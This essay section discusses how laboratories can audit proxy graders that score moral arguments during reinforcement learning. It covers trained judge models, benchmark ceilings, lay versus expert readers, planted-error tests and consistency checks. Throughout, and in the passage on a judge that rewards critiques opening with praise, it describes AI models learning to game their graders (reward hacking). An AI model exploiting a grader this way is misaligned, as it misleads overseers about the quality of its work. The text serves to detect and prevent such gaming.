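Before training, Qwen's ranking error was 0.108 with immediate ratings and 0.100 when it reasoned first, so leaving out the reasoning raised its error only slightly. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, had errors of 0.065 and 0.050. Training improved Qwen on all five test sets, closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and often brought Qwen level with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

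Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. The table covers the critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the critique | Number | Untrained judge's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more, untrained | Rated 0.9 or more, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge gave near-perfect marks to about 17 almost worthless model-written critiques. The trained judge's zero counts are encouraging, but by the rule of three, finding no such errors in 58 critiques is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The counts also don't measure milder errors, such as giving 0.7 to a critique that deserves 0.1.

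The difference between 29% and 10% probably exaggerates how much models are fooled by text from other models. When Cooper and colleagues built the dataset, they generated many critiques with language models, had their best model judges rate them, kept those that the judges disagreed on or rated highly, and then chose from these by hand. The bad model-written critiques had therefore passed a filter that favoured overrated ones, while the human-written ones had not. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this selection fairly weak, since nobody had chosen the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

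The filtered critiques may be more relevant to an audit, however, because thousands of steps of reinforcement learning also favour whatever the proxy grader overrates. The grader is therefore likely to overrate a trained model's flawed arguments more often than flawed arguments in general.

The researchers also checked whether the trained judge had merely learned to recognise a language model's style, by rewording the test critiques and having both judges rate them again. The ratings hardly changed, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one. This rules out simple memorising of phrases. But the untrained judge's ratings were just as stable, and it still overrated bad critiques, so stable ratings don't show that a judge is accurate. The untrained judge may have been misled by a confident tone or the outward form of an objection, which could survive a paraphrase.

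Results were less consistent on Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. Short training may partly explain this. In the main experiment, the judge went through the training data three times. The researchers later trained it for twelve passes on one split, using fewer critiques.

| Ranking error on one test set | Untrained | Three passes, 343 critiques | Twelve passes, 262 critiques |
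|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

A few hundred expert ratings thus halved the judge's error in English. At ten minutes each, 262 readings take about 44 hours, most of the example laboratory's 50-hour budget. A laboratory that uses its readings to improve the judge can't use them again to audit it, for the reasons given in the first section.

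The audit may also need different experts. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a judge trained on them mainly learns her standards. If she audited a model trained against that judge, she would probably be slow to notice faults that her ratings had trained the judge to overlook. A philosopher with different training would be a more independent check.

### Model scores and the experts' ceiling

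Models have quickly become better at judging philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues track this progress with the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks: LMCA (60%), a consistency test (20%), and 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory (20%). The consistency test checks, for example, that a model never assigns "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100 (±2.1). The estimated ceiling is about 91, based on a ceiling of 85 for LMCA and about 100 for the other two benchmarks (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so the best models have probably moved closer to the ceiling since August 2026. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate around August 2027.

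The index only partly measures how well models judge arguments. The best models scored near the maximum on decision theory but well below it on LMCA. Even if Opus 5 got full marks on the other two benchmarks, it would need 56 on LMCA to get its index score of 73.6, so its ratings must correlate with the experts' at 0.56 or more.

A model at the LMCA ceiling would correlate with the experts' ratings at about 0.85, while two experts correlate with each other at about 0.72. It would predict an expert's grade better than another expert could, in seconds and for a few cents. This is a serious case against paying philosophers to read a sample of ordinary arguments, and it gets stronger every year.

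Experts would still have two advantages. A high LMCA score shows that a model agrees with the experts, including where they are wrong, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. LMCA also measures agreement on critiques that weren't written to score well with the model being tested, whereas a proxy grader has to judge arguments that training has shaped to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

A small weakness in a judge can do great harm in training without much effect on its benchmark score. Suppose a judge is as good as the noise in the ratings allows, except that it gives full marks to any critique that opens by praising the other side. If about 15 of the 1,461 critiques (1%) open this way and deserve a score of 0.1, the judge's LMCA score falls only from 85 to about 81, assuming quality has a mean and standard deviation of 0.3. A model trained against this judge could learn to open every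 argument with praise. Every argument would then get full marks, and the ratings would carry no information about quality.

Liu and colleagues similarly found in practice that better agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't prevent reward hacking. The trained Qwen judge has not yet been tested this way, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes optimising models against it as the next step. A benchmark score is therefore a reasonable way to choose a proxy grader, but only reading the trained model's outputs from late in training can show whether the grader is still working.

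Strong models can also use a few expert ratings to grade more arguments. In another use of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues show a model three critiques of the same position with the experts' ratings, then ask it to rate a new critique. They describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate. A laboratory could have experts rate three arguments on each of 100 dilemmas and let a model grade the rest on those dilemmas. But those 300 expert ratings would then be part of a machine grader, which would itself need to be audited.

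### Lay readers and fluent prose

Members of the public are more independent of the proxy grader than another language model would be, and they cost much less to hire than philosophers. The main doubt is whether they can tell a good moral argument from a well-written one.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 286 American adults compare ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. Participants were not told that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

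For each pair, participants chose the passage that seemed more intelligent, more trustworthy and so on, or stated no preference. A participant's score on each quality could run from −10 (always chose GPT-4) to +10 (always chose the student). Participants moderately preferred GPT-4 overall, with median scores of −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and −1 for both trustworthiness and fairness, but they showed no clear preference on compassion.

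When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. Asked how the passages differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Although the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief, its answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

The robbery passages show that such a comparison can miss gaps in reasoning. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man whether or not he fired, and had stolen from a hard-working person to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and that buying drugs with the money would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm. Both passages give much the same reason, though GPT-4's sounds more learned. Both also assume that the robber's plans for the money make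 the robbery worse. A philosopher might well question that assumption, but none of the ten ratings covered gaps in the reasoning.

A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. The participants' comments about wording and length fit this explanation, but participants made these comments after learning that a computer was involved, so they may not describe what influenced the earlier ratings. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style could have contributed, and point out that readers judge a text's meaning partly from its word choice.

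GPT-4 has long been out of date, so the study is now weak evidence of how well models argue, but it is still useful evidence about readers. If lay readers prefer fluent moral vocabulary, they share a weakness with many proxy graders, and lay auditors could approve the same habits that training reinforced.

### Advice columns and expert readers

Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray tested GPT-4o against a stronger opponent than students, the New York University philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that lay participants rated the model's advice above Appiah's. They warn that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, and that lay readers might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning.

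Their own study is unusual because it also includes expert readers. It used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its advice would resemble his style. The readers were 100 members of the public, 69 business students, and 17 experts from a group of academics and clergy. Some readers rated single pieces of advice, while others chose the more useful of two without knowing who wrote each.

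| Readers | Chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| Experts | 55.5% |

The experts were no more likely than chance to prefer the philosopher's advice. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that experts can spot the weaknesses in machine-written moral prose, but it is weak. Only 11 experts made these choices, and the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so a strong preference for either author remains possible. The question was also about usefulness to the person asking, and an expert can rightly call advice useful even if the argument for it has a gap.

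In a larger experiment with 642 lay participants, GPT-4 imitated a professional's style, and participants who didn't know the source chose its advice 53.7% of the time. This near-even split doesn't prove that style explains the earlier result, because Appiah was also a much stronger opponent than the students.

The result changed when participants could see which advice came from a machine. They then chose it only 46.8% of the time. Similarly, *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them. In an audit, the experts usually know that a model wrote everything. This may lower all their grades, but it shouldn't distort a comparison between two checkpoints if the experts can't tell which checkpoint wrote each argument.

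### Philosophers' answers before a lay panel

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay readers recognise the work of professional philosophers. They divided answering a moral question into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and naming any further information needed. Lay judges then compared pairs of answers on each task.

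Their first experiment used 12 cases from published datasets. For each case, the researchers selected the best answer from members of the public and compared it with answers from six language models. According to 590 lay judges, no model was significantly worse than the public on any task, and several were better. GPT-4o had the largest advantage at identifying relevant features, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answer.

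Published cases make the task easier because they already leave out most irrelevant details. The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. The researchers also added answers from 12 professional moral philosophers, who each answered three cases, and again chose the best answer to each case.

A group of 586 lay judges rated three models significantly below the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, winning the equivalent of about 41% of comparisons. The models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful for an audit, because if a laboratory's dilemmas contain only relevant facts, its auditors can't tell whether the model has learned to pick them out.

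The philosophers' answers were not reliably better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Their largest advantage, in reaching a clear conclusion, was equivalent to winning between 52% and 53% of comparisons and could easily be chance. Kilov and colleagues had expected philosophers to do better, but conclude that lay people reasoned roughly as well on these cases.

Another explanation is that the philosophers' answers were better in ways lay judges didn't notice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no philosopher judged the answers. The judges also had trouble agreeing. On average, 73% of the people who saw each comparison chose the more popular answer, but with about eight judges per comparison, choosing at random would give about 64%.

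Nobody knows how closely lay grades of moral arguments follow expert ones. A simple experiment would settle this by having philosophers and lay readers grade the same arguments, including some with known flaws. Until someone runs it, a laboratory can't assume that a crowd will find the missing step in the hospital argument.

### What a lay reading is worth

Lay readings cost much less than expert ones. Meincke and colleagues paid each member of the public $15 and each expert $250, or about $2.90 per usable lay response and $39 per usable expert response. The expert figure is well above the $8 to $12 per reading estimated from Mercor's advertised rates.

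A laboratory could use lay grades to make an expert audit more precise, much as the section on sampling used proxy scores. Suppose lay readers grade 3,000 arguments for $8,700 and experts grade 300 of the same ones. If lay and expert grades correlate at 0.5, the result is as precise as 387 expert readings alone. The 87 extra expert readings would have cost about $3,400 at $39 each and about $1,000 or less at Mercor's rates. If the correlation is 0.7, the lay grades replace 237 expert readings, worth about $9,200 at the higher price and at most $2,800 at the lower one. Lay grading therefore saves money only if lay readers agree closely with experts and the experts are expensive. A laboratory can estimate that agreement for about $870 by having lay readers grade the 300 arguments its experts have already read.

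## Tests of the experts' own standard

An audit treats an expert's grade as better than a lay reader's or a model's. But experts have no answer key for moral questions either, so a laboratory needs to know which of their findings it can rely on and how to check them.

### Strong and weak moral experts

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. Strong experts know the correct moral position, or at least reliably believe it, and draw the right practical conclusions from it. Weak experts know several positions that philosophers consider possibly correct, and can reliably work out what follows from each. The distinction mirrors the one in logic between valid arguments, whose conclusions follow from their premises, and sound arguments, which are valid and also have true premises. A weak expert can produce valid arguments, but only a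 strong expert can know that they are sound. Mintz-Woo uses "valid" broadly, to include good inductive reasoning.

A laboratory can't recruit strong experts, because it has no way to recognise them. Moral philosophers disagree widely although they have much the same information. Mintz-Woo argues that even if one group held true moral beliefs more often than the rest, there would be no generally reliable way to identify it. Weak expertise is easier to test, because a laboratory can check whether a candidate notices a step that doesn't follow. A good lawyer might find a gap as quickly as a moral philosopher, but moral philosophers usually know more about moral theories and how to apply them.

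Weak expertise is enough to find the missing step in the hospital argument. Two philosophers who disagree about whether to tell the family can both see that nothing in the argument explains why the patient's right passes to relatives.

If the model adds the premise that a patient's right to information passes to the family at death, the conclusion follows, but only a strong expert could know whether the premise is true. The auditors can certify only that anyone who accepts these premises should accept the conclusion.

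The model could easily game that certificate if auditors checked only for validity. It could make the argument valid by adding the premise "if patients have a right to information about their care, the hospital must tell the family", without giving anyone a reason to believe that premise. Auditors should therefore also check whether the argument defends the premises that an informed opponent would deny. This still requires only weak expertise, because an auditor can know what opponents would say without knowing who is right.

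### Flaws that auditors can and cannot find

The table sorts flaws by what an auditor can do about them.

| Flaw | Example from the hospital case | Can an auditor find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | The patient had a right to information, so the family has one | Yes, by working through the inference |
| Equivocation | "Right to know" means a legal right in one sentence and a moral claim in the next | Yes, by keeping to one meaning and rereading |
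| Misreported fact or source | The argument cites a rule on disclosure that says nothing about relatives | Yes, by looking it up |
| Ignored objection | The argument never mentions that the slip didn't cause the death | Yes, if the auditor knows the objection |
| Irrelevance | A paragraph praises the surgeon's long career | Usually |
| False premise that almost everyone accepts | – | No |
| Consideration that neither the auditors nor the model has thought of | – | No |

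The last two rows have no current example, because anyone who could supply one would already have found the flaw, but there are many from the past. For instance, Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature, and a panel of his contemporaries might well have passed an argument that relied on that claim. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it probably shares many of its auditors' blind spots, and its agreement with them is weak evidence that a premise is true.

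Ignored objections and irrelevance are less clear-cut than the faults in the first three rows because judging them depends on a view of what matters. In Mintz-Woo's account, a weak expert knows the positions that today's philosophers take seriously, and he doesn't assume that these are the positions most likely to be true. An auditor may therefore fault an argument from an unfashionable theory for ignoring an objection that the theory's supporters answered long ago.

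Misreported sources are the easiest flaws to prove but take the longest to check. In ten minutes, a philosopher can follow an argument but perhaps not look up everything it cites. A laboratory could have an assistant check the citations first, so that the philosopher can spend those minutes on the reasoning.

### What two experts agreed on in MoReBench

*MoReBench* is the largest attempt to write down an expert standard for moral reasoning. Its 53 experts, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 cases. A second expert could edit or add criteria, and the research team reviewed the result.

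For 100 of the cases, two experts independently judged whether answers from three models met each criterion. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree half the time by chance, this kappa means they agreed on about 88% of the judgments.

This is good agreement, but on a narrow question. Two people can agree on whether an answer mentions public trust without agreeing that a good answer has to mention it. Since the second expert edited the first one's rubric instead of writing a new one, the kappa can't show whether two philosophers would have listed the same considerations.

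*MoReBench* also includes a check for bias towards one verdict. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. A model judge graded all of them with the rubrics. The two sets of high-quality arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 30 cases, the true difference could be as large as about 0.09, but a strong preference for one side would probably have been detected.

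The scores are surprisingly low. Full marks are 1, so the best arguments that experts could write in about 500 words missed a substantial part of the criteria in other experts' rubrics. When a model's argument misses criteria, the length of the list may be as much the reason as the quality of the argument.

### The re-examination of MoReBench

Models' answers score only about 60 to 75 out of 100 on these rubrics. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, the philosophers Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argue that the experts' criteria cause much of the shortfall. They had models write a rubric for each case, as the experts had done, and compared the two sets of rubrics.

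On 100 cases, rubrics written by three leading models contained 84% to 89% of the considerations in the experts' rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72. The models could apparently identify many considerations that they left out when writing a single argument. Such omissions are often appropriate, since a good argument doesn't mention everything.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the experts' lacked. Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the expert's, a ratio of 2.26, even though they had deliberately chosen cases in which the experts seemed to have the most unique points. In one case, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a favourite band after allegations against its singer. Only the model's rubric noted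 that a lifelong fan may be biased, and only the expert's noted that the other band members may be blameless. Both points clearly matter, and an auditor using just one of the rubrics would have missed one of them.

Zhu and Lazar then tested whether the experts had worded their criteria as instructed. *MoReBench* told them that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and a second model reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

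One case is about someone who hesitates to take medication that their therapist recommends. The expert's criterion required the answer to say that making a habit of ignoring the therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. This was too narrow, since a very good answer could leave that point out. The new version requires the answer to address the person's reasons for hesitating and the significance of the recommendation, given their worsening condition.

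### Weighing the reply

The re-examination finds real faults in the experts' rubrics, but its headline numbers exaggerate them. Models did the matching, sorting, rewriting and grading. GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were unique to one side, and its rubrics came out furthest ahead of the experts', with a ratio of 4.44. Its rubrics were also much longer, with about 36 criteria per case in one sample of 100 cases, compared with about 23 in the experts', so they had more chances to include something unique.

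About 59% of the points found only in models' rubrics concerned practical wisdom and framing or the limits of what one can know, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way or separating facts from assumptions. If we count only consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models have 1,448 unique points and the experts 1,330, which lowers the ratio from 2.26 to about 1.1. Balanced framing can improve an argument, but a model can also learn to use it to impress a grader.

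The 84% to 89% is hard to interpret because a model with three billion parameters captured 81%, and one with eight billion captured 86%, which was more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. The judge may also have been generous in finding matches. Scoring each rubric against the expert's list for a different case would give a rough estimate of this.

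The 44% figure came from GPT-5.4, the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar tried as judges of generality. On a sample of 100 cases, only 23.8% of the experts' criteria broke the rule according to all three models, though this was still higher than the 5.8% for model-written criteria. GPT-5.4 on its own also failed 31% of the model-written criteria.

Scores were almost certain to rise, because a general criterion is easier to satisfy than a specific one. The rewritten rubrics also distinguish less well between models. A four-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on them, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9 and above Claude Sonnet 4's 84.2.

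An audit needs some of the experts' demanding wording. In a case about retracting a scientific paper, the expert's criterion required the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the matching criterion from a model required it only to acknowledge the legal risks. One answer failed the expert's version and passed the model's. Zhu and Lazar treat such pairs as evidence that the experts' standard is too strict, but a model trained on the easier version could earn the credit just by mentioning a lawsuit. The editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same weakness in medical rubrics, which rewarded naming a relevant item without analysing it.

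Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, describe another low score that came partly from the standard. They gave models passages from encyclopedia articles on moral theories and either the premises or the conclusion of an argument, then asked for the missing part. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1. Some lost all credit because they split a two-part claim into two correct halves and the judge matched neither half with the reference answer. Telling models how many premises to give raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. But when all five models in the follow-up got the same improved instructions, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58, so the format explains at most part of the shortfall.

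Human review also couldn't fill the gaps in their reference answers, because a single model had extracted all the arguments and the reviewers concentrated on removing bad ones, not on adding ones the model had overlooked. An expert who only corrects a model's list of considerations would have the same problem.

### When the gap is the experts' omission

A gap between proxy and expert scores can therefore also arise because the proxy rightly credits something that the experts overlooked or that their standard ignores. A constant omission affects both checkpoints equally and cancels when the laboratory compares them, but not if the model improves in a way the experts fail to notice. If training taught the model to ask whether Alex is biased, and the experts never thought of that question, the proxy's score would rise while their grades stayed flat, and the growing gap would look like reward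 hacking.

The laboratory can check for this once the auditors have submitted their grades. Suppose it picks 40 arguments at random from those that the proxy rated much higher than the auditor did. For each one, it gives a second expert the auditor's criticisms and the proxy's reasons for awarding credit, rewritten in the same plain style so that the expert can't tell which came from a model. The expert decides which points are valid. If the proxy's reasons are valid in 10 of the 40 cases, the auditors' standard accounts for a noticeable part of the gap, and the laboratory should revise its instructions to the auditors before attributing the gap to the training run.

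This test takes about seven hours at ten minutes per argument. It can't reveal points that both the proxy and the auditors missed. If a model has learned to fool the proxy, the proxy may also give persuasive reasons for undeserved credit, so the second expert should check each reason against the argument itself.

### Planted errors

Planting errors tests auditors without settling any moral question, because whoever planted an error knows where it is. Medical journals have tried this on their reviewers. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, three altered papers, one after another, each with nine major errors and five minor ones.

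| Experiment | Major flaws planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

These rates are about half the 60% assumed earlier for philosophers. If an auditor catches only 30% of flaws, 300 clean readings are consistent with a flaw rate of up to about 3.3%.

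Attempts to help reviewers detect more errors had little effect. Godlee and colleagues found no difference in detection when they hid the authors' names from reviewers or asked reviewers to sign their reports. In the later experiment, a training session for some reviewers and a self-teaching package for others had only small effects. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

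Choosing better reviewers might do more. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper about predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors that reviewers found in the first of the three papers. If all the reviewers had been equally good, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 at most. The extra variation suggests that reviewers' detection rates varied by roughly 16 percentage points around the average of 29%, though some of this may reflect effort rather than skill. Testing each candidate on 20 planted errors would measure their detection rate to within about 20 points, enough to drop the weakest reviewers but not to rank the others.

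The low counts may understate what reviewers noticed. The physician Trisha Greenhalgh unknowingly took part in one of the *BMJ*'s experiments. In a 2015 letter, she recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to supply more. The editors never asked for them. She was sure that many other reviewers had responded to the paper as she had. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, replied that she had no evidence for this and that the journal had run similar studies more than once.

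The results of Schroter and colleagues suggest that Greenhalgh's explanation accounts for only part of the problem. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than the others did, but they should have listed few if reviewers mostly stopped once they had enough to reject a paper. Over 60% of them identified the most commonly noticed error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection and so had no reason to stop early.

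The number of flaws per text matters when a laboratory applies these results. A reader who has a 29% chance of catching each of nine independent errors has a 95% chance of catching at least one. A moral argument with a single missing step gives the reader only one chance. Test arguments for auditors should therefore contain one planted flaw each, or the test will make the auditors look much better at flagging bad arguments than they are. But a moral argument of a page or so is far shorter than a medical paper, which should make a flaw easier to find, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

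### How to plant a flaw in an argument

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make good test items, although none of its five datasets covers ethics. For one dataset of difficult science questions, a language model wrote step-by-step solutions that led to wrong answers. Experts, most with doctorates in the subject, then revised them where needed so that the error could plausibly fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. Each solution needed one clear first error, so that other experts would agree on where it was. The experts changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 as they were.

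Many candidate items also prove unusable. For another of the datasets, Recchia and colleagues began with 187 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science, and kept only 95. They dropped the rest because the original solution was wrong or too brief to check, or because the model had failed to introduce a reasonable error.

A laboratory could follow a similar procedure with moral arguments. It would start with an argument that two experts consider sound, such as a version of the hospital argument that explains why the patient's right passes to the family. It would delete the explanation, edit the surrounding text to hide the cut, and have a third expert confirm that the argument now has a gap and no other new fault. Auditors would get credit only for naming the gap. An auditor who marks the argument down for its cold tone hasn't found the gap, and would miss it in an argument with a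 warmer tone. Recchia and colleagues built their datasets partly because earlier tests of oversight seldom checked whether judges had found the real problem.

Auditors' knowledge of the test can also change their behaviour. In a medical dataset, clinicians reviewed a model's answers to 319 questions. For the last 170, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model was right only about 20% of the time. One clinician, who reviewed every answer, then agreed with the model less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%), while the agreement of the others hardly changed. Auditors who know that an audit contains many planted errors may similarly become more suspicious, and so detect a larger share of the errors but also raise more false alarms. The laboratory should mix a few planted errors into every batch, never tell auditors how many, and include sound arguments as controls.

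The same dataset shows that comparing answers with an official key doesn't always reveal who is wrong. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet, yet each chose the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose it. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether both clinicians had made a mistake, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they left those questions out of their main results.

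An auditor can also use two readers' flags on the same text to make a rough estimate of how many flaws both readers missed. Two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences in 220 model-written arguments about surgery. They both flagged 598 sentences, and 479 others got a flag from only one doctor. Assuming that every flag was correct, that the doctors were equally skilled, and that their misses were independent, each doctor caught about 71% of the flawed sentences, and about 96 flawed sentences got no flag from either. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. An audit that already collects second readings could make this estimate without collecting more data. False alarms would distort the estimate, and it would be too low if the readers shared a blind spot.

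Planted errors are similarly limited to flaws that somebody can think of and that other experts agree are flaws, so a laboratory can't plant a false premise that everyone accepts. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than those a model learns, because training reinforces whatever gets past the grader. A laboratory can partly address this by collecting gaps that auditors have found in arguments from late in training and inserting them into new arguments, but the collection will still leave out any gaps that auditors haven't found.

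### Contradictions across answers

Consistency checks don't require anyone to know where the flaw is. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes one that Cooper and colleagues call ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). It uses questions about probabilities and preferences whose answers have to fit together. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, but only the 567 that the team checked and approved count towards the index.

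One type is the rule mentioned earlier, that "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

In the hospital case, let A be "the hospital should tell the family" and B be "the family would want to know". Suppose one copy of a model gives A a probability of 60%, and a separate copy gives "A and B" a probability of 70%. A is true whenever both claims are true, so "A and B" can't be more probable than A. The model's two answers are therefore inconsistent, whether or not the hospital should tell the family.

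A bet shows why this is a mistake and not just untidy. Suppose the model treats its probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true. A trader could then buy a ticket on A from the model for 60 cents and sell the model a ticket on "A and B" for 70 cents.

| What is true | Trader receives on A | Trader pays on "A and B" | Trader's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
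| A but not B | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Not A | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The trader makes money in every case. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of probabilities fits the rules of probability exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. Checking this requires only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the claims, so it reveals the contradiction even though nobody could settle a real bet on whether the hospital should tell the family.

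A single constraint is easy to satisfy. A model that answers 50% to every question never violates the one above, but it does violate the rule that P(A and B) and P(A and not B) must add up to P(A), because its two answers add up to 100%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) therefore tests everything that a set of forecasts implies and measures how much a trader could earn from any inconsistencies. On stock-market questions, the models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. This is some evidence that consistency is a sign of good judgment, but the comparison was possible only because the forecasts could eventually be checked against share prices.

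A consistent view can still be wrong. A model that gave 100% to "only the hospital's reputation matters" and to everything that follows from it could pass every test. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the hospital example, the 60% may be too low or the 70% too high.

Cooper and colleagues conclude only that when a model gives inconsistent answers to a set of questions, we shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default. For an audit, the most useful failures would be conflicts between principles in different arguments. For example, the model might argue in the hospital case that a patient's rights end at death, but in an organ donation case that a dead person's refusal still binds the doctors. Each argument could look fine on its own, and an auditor who reads one answer per dilemma, as the sampling plan recommends, would probably never see the two together. The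 laboratory therefore needs a separate set of paired dilemmas for this check.

Some apparent contradictions are not faults. A model instructed to argue for one side may use a principle in one case and reject it in another, as a lawyer would. *Revealed Rationality* recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a set of questions, since probabilities given in different roles need not agree. The two cases may also differ in a way that matters. Refusing organ donation concerns the person's own body, whereas disclosure to the family concerns other people. Whether this difference justifies different treatment is itself a moral question, so checks on principles require more judgment than checks on probabilities. Like expert grades, they also become less informative if the laboratory trains on them.

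### Checking the auditors for consistency

Experts' grades must also be consistent. Removing a necessary premise shouldn't raise an argument's grade, and neither should adding an irrelevant paragraph. The most valuable test for moral arguments uses pairs of arguments that have the same gap but reach opposite verdicts. One argument says that the patient had a right to information about their own care, so the hospital must tell the family about the slip. The other says that the patient had a right to confidentiality, so the hospital must not tell them. Both assume without argument that a right the patient had in life still applies after death.

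Suppose the laboratory makes 50 such pairs and each auditor reads only one argument from any pair. If the auditors notice the gap in 40% of the arguments for telling and 70% of those for silence, the difference is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. The auditors are then very probably reading more critically when they dislike the verdict. The laboratory can learn this without deciding which verdict is right.

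If the gap is easier to excuse in one argument of a pair than in the other, perhaps because some country's law fills it, different detection rates would be reasonable. An expert from each side of the question should therefore confirm that the two gaps are equally serious before the auditors see the arguments. Even then, the test can detect only a preference for one verdict over the other. If all the auditors assume that the dead have rights, they will pass both arguments at the same rate, and their grades will look consistent.
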